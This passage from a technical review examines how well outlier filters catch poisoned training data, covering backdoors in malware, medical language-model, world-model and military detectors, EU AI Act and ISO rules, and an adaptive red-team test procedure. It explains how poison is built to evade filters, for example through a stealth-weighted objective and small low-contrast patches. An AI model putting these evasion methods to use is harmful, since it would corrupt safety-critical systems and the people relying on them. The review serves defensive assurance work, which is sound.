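The detectors that did best on clean data were mostly the ones that poison hurt most. With only 1% poison, the F1 score of the nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.85 to about 0.34. Like the nearest-neighbour filter, this detector is fragile because a few planted attack records give later attacks close neighbours. Randomly assigning records to the training and test sets may have exaggerated the effect, because a planted record could come from nearly the same moment as an attack in the test set.

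Poisoning did not degrade the isolation forest, but the detector misses 42% of attacks even when its training data is clean.

Ozbek and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks. Their adversary picked attack records at random or chose those closest to the average normal record. A third test added random noise to normal records, which did little harm. The detector based on main directions was among the most stable in the table, yet Rubinstein and colleagues defeated a network monitor of the same type. The two studies use different data, but the difference in attacks probably explains much of the difference in results.

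The researchers also did not try filtering the training data, so the study shows how much harm poisoned data does once it is in the training set, but not how much of it a filter would remove. They set each detector's alarm threshold on clean, labelled records that included examples of attacks. Many plant operators would not have such records.

### Malware: unusual files go into the training set

Some malware detection systems seek out the unusual files that an outlier filter would remove. Malicious and harmless software both change over time, and a classifier learns most from files that differ from those it has already seen. A drift detector scores each new file for how unusual it is, and analysts label the highest-scoring files and add them to the training set.

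An adversary can exploit this, because poison that a filter would delete for looking strange now goes to the front of the queue. The analyst's check doesn't stop a clean-label backdoor, in which the adversary submits harmless programs that contain a trigger, the analyst correctly labels them harmless, and the adversary later adds the trigger to malware.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested evasion and poisoning attacks on Windows and Android files. Their adversary knew a tenth of the training files but not the defender's models, and could add features to a program but not remove them, since that might break it. To succeed, malware had to be classified as harmless and stay out of the 500 files that the drift detector ranked most unusual, which analysts would inspect. The adversary therefore wants its poison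 to look unusual during training and its malware to look ordinary later.

Much of the success in these experiments is due to the trigger itself, which often worked without any poison. With a small trigger on Android files, the classifier labelled 72% of the malware harmless before poisoning and 88% after the defender had trained on 4,000 poisoned files. On Windows files, the largest trigger fooled the classifier every time, even without poison.

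Adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful against both checks together. One of the drift detectors, CADE, uses an autoencoder and scores a file by its distance from the centre of each class. The autoencoder has to reconstruct every training file, so it must keep the poisoned files apart from one another. Because there is little room near the centre of the harmless class, adding poisoned files makes the network move files with the trigger further out, where they look unusual. In one test on Windows files, the average distance of files with the trigger from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. A larger autoencoder did not show this pattern on the same files.

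Yang and colleagues assumed that the drift detector would select the poisoned files but did not measure whether it would, so their experiments do not show whether those files would get into the training data. The adversary designed the trigger to make malware resemble harmless software, so a harmless program with the trigger might not look unusual enough to be selected. Analysts can also examine only a limited number of files. If they examine 500 a month, 100 poisoned files would take up a fifth of one month's capacity, and 4,000 would take up all of it for eight months.

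### Medicine

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a public text collection, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors, which can directly harm patients. They still scored as well as clean models on the public benchmarks developers use for medical language models, so a hospital relying on those benchmarks would not have noticed the poisoning.

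Alber and colleagues propose checking the model's answers and leaving the training data unchanged. Their method compares the medical claims in an answer with a graph of established biomedical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. That figure does not show whether a filter could have removed the misinformation before training. Well-written misinformation would probably be hard to detect with the filters that developers use on web text.

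Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, studied a much simpler kind of model. Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs, and one of their data sets uses patient records to predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. They designed poisoning attacks and a defence called TRIM, which works in rounds:

1. Fit the model to a part of the data.
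2. Rank all the examples by the model's error on them.
3. Keep the examples with the smallest errors, as many as the defender believes are clean.
4. Fit the model again to those, and repeat until the selection stops changing.

TRIM resembles the loss filter, except that poison deleted in one round no longer affects the next fit. Jagielski and colleagues prove an upper bound on the damage an attack can do against TRIM. However, the defender has to guess how much of the data is poisoned, and the method assumes that poison has larger errors than clean data. Neither medical study shows how a hospital's outlier filter would perform against an adversary who had planned for it.

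### Simulated robots that learn from their own records

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested TRIM and a filter that examines whole recordings as defences for world models. A world model predicts what will happen if a machine takes a given action, and the machine's controller uses these predictions to compare many possible actions before choosing one. Developers may train the model on a large general data set, then adapt it with records from the robot that will use it.

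In the main experiments, the researchers adapted each model on 5,000 recorded steps. The adversary could alter the outcome of up to 10% of them, and knew the model and its training procedure. It first searched for a harmful world model that still resembled the real one, then altered the records so that training would move the model towards it. The altered records minimise

(1 − α) · (1 − cos(g_poison, g_target)) + α · Σ(dᵢ − eᵢ)².

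The first part is the gradient matching that Geiping and colleagues used on images. It is small when training on the altered records pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the harmful model's predictions. The second part is the stealth term. For each altered step i, dᵢ is the distance between the false and true outcomes, and eᵢ is the clean model's ordinary prediction error. The term is small when the alterations are about as large as these errors. A larger α gives more weight to stealth and less to damage.

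The filter compares each recorded outcome with the clean model's prediction and keeps a running total of the excess error. If Sₜ is the total after step t, then

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − κ),

where xₜ is the error at step t, m is the typical error on clean data and κ is an allowance for noise. Suppose m is 0.30 and κ is 0.05. An error of 0.40 at every step adds 0.05 each time, so the total reaches 1 after 20 steps. An error of 0.33 never adds anything. The filter flags a recording if its highest total exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set on clean recordings to give about 5% false alarms.

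The table shows two of the simulated tasks, a robot arm that pushes an object and a humanoid that walks. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned recording scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Stealth weight α | AUC | Poisoned recordings flagged | Clean recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Pushing | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
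| Pushing | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Walking | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Walking | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

The adversary designed the attack to pass this kind of check, since the stealth term limits roughly what the filter measures. At α = 0.9, the filter is close to useless, but the attack still did harm. In one walking test, the average score over ten attempts fell from 866 to 521, though scores varied widely.

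TRIM made the result worse. The walking score fell to 183 when the defender discarded the 20% of steps with the largest errors. Hu and colleagues suspect that the poisoned steps caused TRIM to delete clean ones, which would increase the poisoned share of the data.

The researchers caution that these results do not prove that every sequential detector would fail to distinguish the poison from clean data. They tried one natural design, and the walking test had only ten poisoned recordings and ten clean ones for measuring false alarms. A defender who adapted to the attack might find something else to measure. The attack also leaves a trace in the trained model, whose prediction error on the pushing task roughly doubled, but by the time a defender measures that error, the robot is already using the model.

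Making the attack harder to detect also reduced the damage it did. On the pushing task, the attack lowered the score from 1,784 to 1,641, while a version that steered the model towards a random target instead of a carefully chosen one lowered it to 1,476 with alterations of about the same size. In most of the experiments, the adversary altered the model's internal representation of each outcome, although a real intruder would be more likely to reach the raw sensor readings. A preliminary test suggests that the attack can also work on raw readings.

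### Military images

Armed forces sometimes train object detectors on public image collections because they have too few pictures of their own. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor attack on such a detector and built a filter to find the poisoned images. They collected their own data set of 1,456 photographs of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars. The adversary pastes a small coloured patch into some of the training images and labels the objects in them as trucks. A patch on a real tank might then make the detector report a truck.

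The attack did not work very well. With 20% of the images poisoned, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. With 40%, it succeeded up to 52% of the time, but the detector's F1 score on clean images fell from 94% to about 72%, which a developer would notice. The poisoned detectors also mistook many objects without a patch for trucks, in many cases at least as often as they did objects with one, so the wrong labels may have caused most of the errors.

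The AutoDetect filter uses an autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs. The autoencoder reconstructs each image, and the filter computes the average reconstruction error in each small square. It flags the image if the worst square has a much larger error than squares in clean images usually do. The defender needs some clean images to set this standard, and 99 were enough for the military data. The filter's AUC was 0.941 on the military images and 0.965 and 0.970 on two general collections. Several anomaly detectors from factory inspection did no better than chance on one of the general collections, probably because ordinary photographs vary more than factory images.

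Liezenga and colleagues did not test the filter against an adaptive attacker. Their main test used one patch throughout, at 25 by 25 pixels, the same size as the squares the filter examines. Their other tests suggest that such an attacker might try smaller or lower-contrast patches. On one general collection, the filter's AUC fell to 0.503 for patches of 10 by 10 pixels, and shrinking the squares to match raised it only to 0.632. A patch with less contrast was also harder to find at most sizes.

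The researchers doubt that such small patches could do much harm. However, in their attack experiments at 30% poison, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate of any size, 39%, against one of the two detectors. The wrong labels, rather than the patch, may have caused most of these successes, so the experiments do not settle the question. The researchers also did not train a detector on the filtered images, and they pasted every patch in digitally, while an opponent in the field would have to attach a real one to a vehicle.

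### Evidence from real attacks

Researchers staged all the attacks in this section using recorded or simulated data, so these studies cannot show how often outlier filters have stopped real attacks or failed to.

A failure of this kind would also be hard to recognise. The filter would raise no alarm, and some time later a detector would miss an attack or a model would give a wrong dose, both of which also happen without an adversary. Even when trained on clean data, the industrial detectors in the table above missed between 14% and 42% of attacks. To trace one such miss to poisoned records, an investigator would need the original training data and some way to tell which records an adversary had planted, which the filter had already failed to do.

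## What a passed data check can show about a safety-critical system

Developers of safety-critical systems, such as a car's sign detector or a program that recommends drug doses, often have to show a regulator or assessor that their training data is sound. Outlier filters and other distribution-based checks, which compare examples or whole data sets with an expected distribution, produce figures that are easy to include as evidence. These figures are better evidence about accidental errors than about deliberate poisoning, and only some current rules and guidance distinguish between the two.

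### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts most of its requirements on high-risk systems. These include AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and AI for uses the Act lists, such as running critical infrastructure.

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". It must also have "the appropriate statistical properties", and providers need suitable practices for matters such as the data's origin, labelling and cleaning. Distribution-based checks can help with much of this, since a developer can compare the data with the population the system will serve and use an outlier filter to look for errors. Article 10 does not mention poisoning. A wrong label planted by an adversary is still an error, but a clean-label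 poison may contain nothing that a reviewer would call an error.

Article 15 treats errors and attacks separately. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires providers, where appropriate, to take "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" that try to manipulate the training data, and names data poisoning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that machine-learning research makes a similar distinction, because both adversarial and non-adversarial causes can change a model's outputs through its training data. Meeting Article 10 therefore does not by itself satisfy paragraph 5 of Article 15. Neither article sets a detection rate for poisoning or a way to measure one.

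These requirements do not bind providers yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The same law took machinery out of the full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead add the high-risk requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

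### Standards for data quality and road vehicles

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 2 (ISO, 2024) lists characteristics that developers can measure, including accuracy, credibility, representativeness and traceability. Its introduction gives incomplete, false and outdated data as examples of poor quality and does not mention attacks. According to ISO's summary (2024), part 3 has requirements for managing data quality but no detailed methods or metrics.

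Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, argue that organisations hardly use the ISO metrics because the standards don't specify how to compute them. They wrote software that computes 20 of them. One metric, "risk of inaccuracy", counts outliers, and another compares a column's distribution with a reference distribution. The software can learn what is normal from clean reference data, or an expert can set the limits. As they injected more errors in their experiments, the scores fell steadily, and so did the performance of models trained on the data. This is good evidence that the metrics respond to accidental errors, but an adversary could read the same definitions and choose values that don't change the scores.

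A small attack also barely changes the score for a whole data set. Suppose 50,000 of a million values are outliers, which gives a score of 0.95, where 1 is best. If an adversary replaces 250 ordinary values with outliers and the metric counts every one, the score falls to 0.94975.

The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, which addresses unsafe behaviour that results from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in a vehicle's AI (ISO, 2024). That scope does not mention attackers. The table of contents includes a chapter on data, with sections on dataset safety analysis and dataset requirements. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) builds on this guidance with a framework for finding hazards that arise from insufficient data. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

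*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of a stop sign detector. One safety requirement is that the detector correctly finds stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames when they are within 80 metres. A backdoored detector could meet that requirement. For example, if one sign in 100 has a certain sticker, a detector that never finds signs with the sticker but finds the others in 97% of frames has an overall rate of about 96%.

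### Guidance that deals with poisoning

According to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, sanitization works better against backdoors when the adversary controls a fairly large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy. NIST also cites a study in which spectral signatures and activation clustering were ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends anomaly detection before training, which it describes as "making it possible to isolate and eliminate poisoned inputs". This claim is more optimistic than the experiments justify. The agencies are more cautious about very large web collections, where they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and ask developers for evidence that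 their filters work.

Two other recommendations in the NSA guidance need qualifying. The agencies suggest that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones an attack. This may be true on average, but Rubinstein and colleagues got their network monitor to accept an attack by adding traffic gradually over three weeks. The agencies also suggest diluting a small amount of poison with more clean data, but Souly and colleagues found that a fine-tuning backdoor hardly weakened when the clean data grew a hundredfold.

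### From a passed check to safe data

A developer who concludes from a passed check that the data contains no harmful poison relies on four premises:

1. Harmful poisoned examples look unusual.
2. The check measures the way in which they are unusual.
3. The threshold removes enough of them.
4. The ones that remain do little harm.

The first premise holds for many attackers who do not plan for a filter, as it did for the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tested. It fails when the poisoned examples differ from clean data only as a group, as with the slightly altered photographs used by Geiping and colleagues, or when the trigger could pass for a natural feature, like the hats used by Khaddaj and colleagues.

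Unusual poison can also pass a check that doesn't measure what makes it unusual. For example, many data-quality tools check one column at a time. A patient record might combine an age of 88, a low body weight and a high dose of warfarin. Each value may be common in the data, but the combination could teach a dosing model to recommend dangerous doses. Learned features capture more combinations, but Qi and colleagues designed poison to pass filters that use them.

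The developer does not know how many poisoned examples the attack needs, so they cannot tell whether the threshold removes enough of them. Developers usually set the threshold as a percentage of the data, but some attacks need only a roughly fixed number of examples, regardless of the dataset's size. If the filter is data-dependent, the adversary can also influence which examples lie above the threshold.

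The certified bounds of Steinhardt and colleagues are the best support for the last premise, but they do not cover neural networks or targeted attacks. Li and colleagues removed most of the poison from one attack, and the attack was no less successful.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If a developer gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, the argument would have a 41% chance of holding. Even if the argument fails, the data may still be safe because nobody attacked it.

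How much a passed check lowers the chance of poisoning depends on whether the attacker designed the data to pass it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has poisoned a data set, and a check rejects 5% of clean data sets and 90% of carelessly poisoned ones. If any poisoning would be careless, a pass lowers the chance that the data is poisoned from 1% to about 0.1%. An adversary who knows the check can try to design poisoned data that it rejects no more often than clean data. If this works, the chance of poisoning after a pass is still 1%.

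### 250 poisoned records in a million

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 records, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter removes the 5% that look most unusual. The number 250 comes from pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, and poisoning other kinds of model may take more or fewer records.

| How the poison scores | Poisoned records removed | Poisoned records left | Clean records removed |
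|---|---|---|---|
| Like clean data | about 12 | about 238 | about 49,988 |
| Half of it in the top 5% | 125 | 125 | 49,875 |
| 90% of it in the top 5% | 225 | 25 | 49,775 |
| All of it in the top 5% | 250 | 0 | 49,750 |

The developer sees 50,000 deletions in every row, and inspecting a sample of them would not help much. In a random sample of 500 deleted records, the developer would expect to find 2.5 poisoned ones if the filter had caught all the poison, and about 0.1 if the poison scored like clean data. In the second case, even a perfect inspector would probably find none, which could also mean that there was no attack.

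A stricter threshold is a poor remedy. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work. To cut 250 poisoned documents to 100 with a filter that cannot recognise the poison, the developer would have to delete 60% of the data.

Deleting the nearly 50,000 clean records also matters, because some are rare but valid cases. Suppose 2,000 records show stop signs partly covered in snow, and 60% of these rank among the most unusual 5%. The filter deletes 1,200 of them, and their share of the data falls from 0.2% to 0.08%. A detector trained on the rest may do worse in snow. In trying to remove errors, the developer would also have made the data less representative, and Article 10 of the AI Act requires representative data.

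### Why detection rates for accidental defects do not carry over

A filter's detection rate is an average over the defects in the test. Suppose an engineer tests a filter on the faults that a fleet of cameras has produced in the past:

| Defect | Share of defects | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or corrupted frame | 60% | 100% |
| Wrong label | 30% | 95% |
| Slight colour shift | 10% | 55% |

The overall detection rate of 94% is a fair forecast for next year's accidental defects if the cameras and the labelling process stay the same. But an adversary has no reason to keep to the mix of defects in the test. An adversary who uses only slight colour shifts lowers the rate to 55%, and a defect that never appeared in the test may lower it further. Testing on more past defects would make the 94% estimate more precise without making it more relevant to an attack.

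Accidental faults do not change in response to the filter, but an adversary who has a copy of it can run it on thousands of candidate examples and submit only the ones that pass. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection*, an entry in a catalogue of assurance techniques, lists scanning an autonomous driving system's training images as a use for these methods. It also lists their limitations, including attacks that mimic normal data and attackers who know the detection method.

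### Testing a filter against an attacker who knows it

A sound test therefore has to include an attacker who plans for the filter. NIST makes this point about evasion attacks, which alter a model's inputs after training. Researchers circumvented 13 existing defences of that kind, and recommend that designers test new defences with adaptive attacks, not just well-known ones. Koh and colleagues showed that the same advice applies to poisoning. A test for a training-data filter could run as follows:

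1. The developer writes down the filter's rule, its features and its threshold, and states what protection it should give, such as keeping an attack's success below 1% when an adversary adds 250 records.
2. A separate team receives all of this, along with the training method and either the clean data or a similar sample. It designs poison to pass the filter and do harm.
3. The developer adds the poison to the data and only then fits the filter and computes the threshold. The developer must not know which records are poisoned or how many there are. If the filter uses a trusted reference set, the team should also try poisoning a few examples in that set.
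4. The developer trains the model as it would for real use, and the team measures the harm on ordinary inputs and on the inputs it was targeting.
5. If the developer changes the filter in response, the team designs a new attack.

Gulciftci and Gursoy, and also Diakonikolas and colleagues, set their filters with knowledge of the poison, which this procedure rules out.

The harm is meaningful only in comparison with other training runs:

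| Training data | Treatment | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No filter | Normal performance |
| Clean | Filter | What the filter costs when nobody attacks |
| Poisoned | No filter | Whether the attack works at all |
| Poisoned | Filter | How much harm gets past the filter |
| Poisoned | Random deletion of as many records | Whether the filter does better than chance |

If an attack fails in all of 20 independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, the team needs about 300 trials without a success. Training a large model that many times may be too expensive, in which case the developer should report the weaker bound its trials support.

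Even then, the result covers only the attacks the team found. A stronger one may exist, as Koh and colleagues showed on the Dogfish photographs. If the model is simple enough for a certified bound, that bound is stronger evidence than a failed search for attacks.

### Reasons to keep the check

A filter that fails against a well-informed adversary can still be worth running because it catches accidents, which are probably much more common than attacks in most organisations. The NSA guidance gives the example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which a comparison of distributions should reveal at once.

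It also stops simple attacks, such as the one Draganov and colleagues tested with a made-up trigger word. Real attacks have sometimes been crude. NIST lists an attempt to mislead Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails, and someone's submission of many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal. A check for sudden volume or near-duplicates might detect either, though NIST does not report which checks were in place.

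Changing an attack to get past a filter can remove most of its effect. This happened to one of the attacks that Li and colleagues redesigned, though another evaded their filter more often and did more harm.

The main drawback of outlier filters is the loss of rare valid records. A developer can avoid some of this loss by setting flagged records aside for review instead of deleting them, then returning the valid ones to the training set. If a filter flags 50,000 records, reviewers might begin with those that cover known hazards, such as snow. The review will not catch clean-label poison.

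### Controls that do not depend on unusualness

**Provenance**, the record of where data came from and who changed it, helps with poisoned data that looks ordinary. The NSA guidance recommends signing each version of a data set and keeping changes in a log that nobody can rewrite. It also recommends cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if the file they are computed from changes. Hashes stop an attack on image collections that store only web addresses, in which an adversary buys expired domains from the list and replaces the images. According to the agencies, an effective version of this attack can cost as little as $60. If the collection's curator published a hash for each original image, a developer can discard any download that does not match. A hash cannot show that the original image was harmless, though, and an ordinary web crawl has no original version to compare with.

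**Access control** limits who can add data and how much. If a system accepts at most 10 records from each contributor, an adversary needs 25 accounts to add 250. For web data, the agencies suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. Limiting each source's contribution also makes partition-based training more useful, since that method protects against only a small number of poisoned examples.

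**A trusted reference set** lets the developer check the main data, for example by comparing models trained on the two sets, as Esfandiari and colleagues propose. The reference set should come from a separate source, through people and systems that the suppliers of the main data cannot influence. It needs stricter protection than the rest of the data, because even a little poison in it can defeat the defences that rely on it.

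Tests after training measure the model's behaviour directly. General benchmarks are not enough, because the poisoned medical models of Alber and colleagues scored as well on them as clean models did. The developer has to decide which failures would be dangerous and test for those, for instance with photographs of stop signs that have stickers, graffiti or snow on them. The University of York describes a hazard analysis that can help the developer choose the tests. The team reviews each data flow as in an ordinary safety analysis, but includes malicious acts among the possible causes of a hazard. The tests still cannot cover every trigger an adversary might choose.

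For this reason, the rest of the system should tolerate a wrong answer from the model. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. In the design Hawkins describes, the camera is one of several sources of information, and the vehicle might also use its location to estimate whether a stop sign is likely. If the map shows a stop sign and the detector finds none, the vehicle can slow down. This works only if the same adversary cannot also change the map.

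If an attack gets through, investigators will need the original data. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces a failure in a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. The developer should therefore keep every version of the training set, the records that the filter removed, and the log of who supplied each record.
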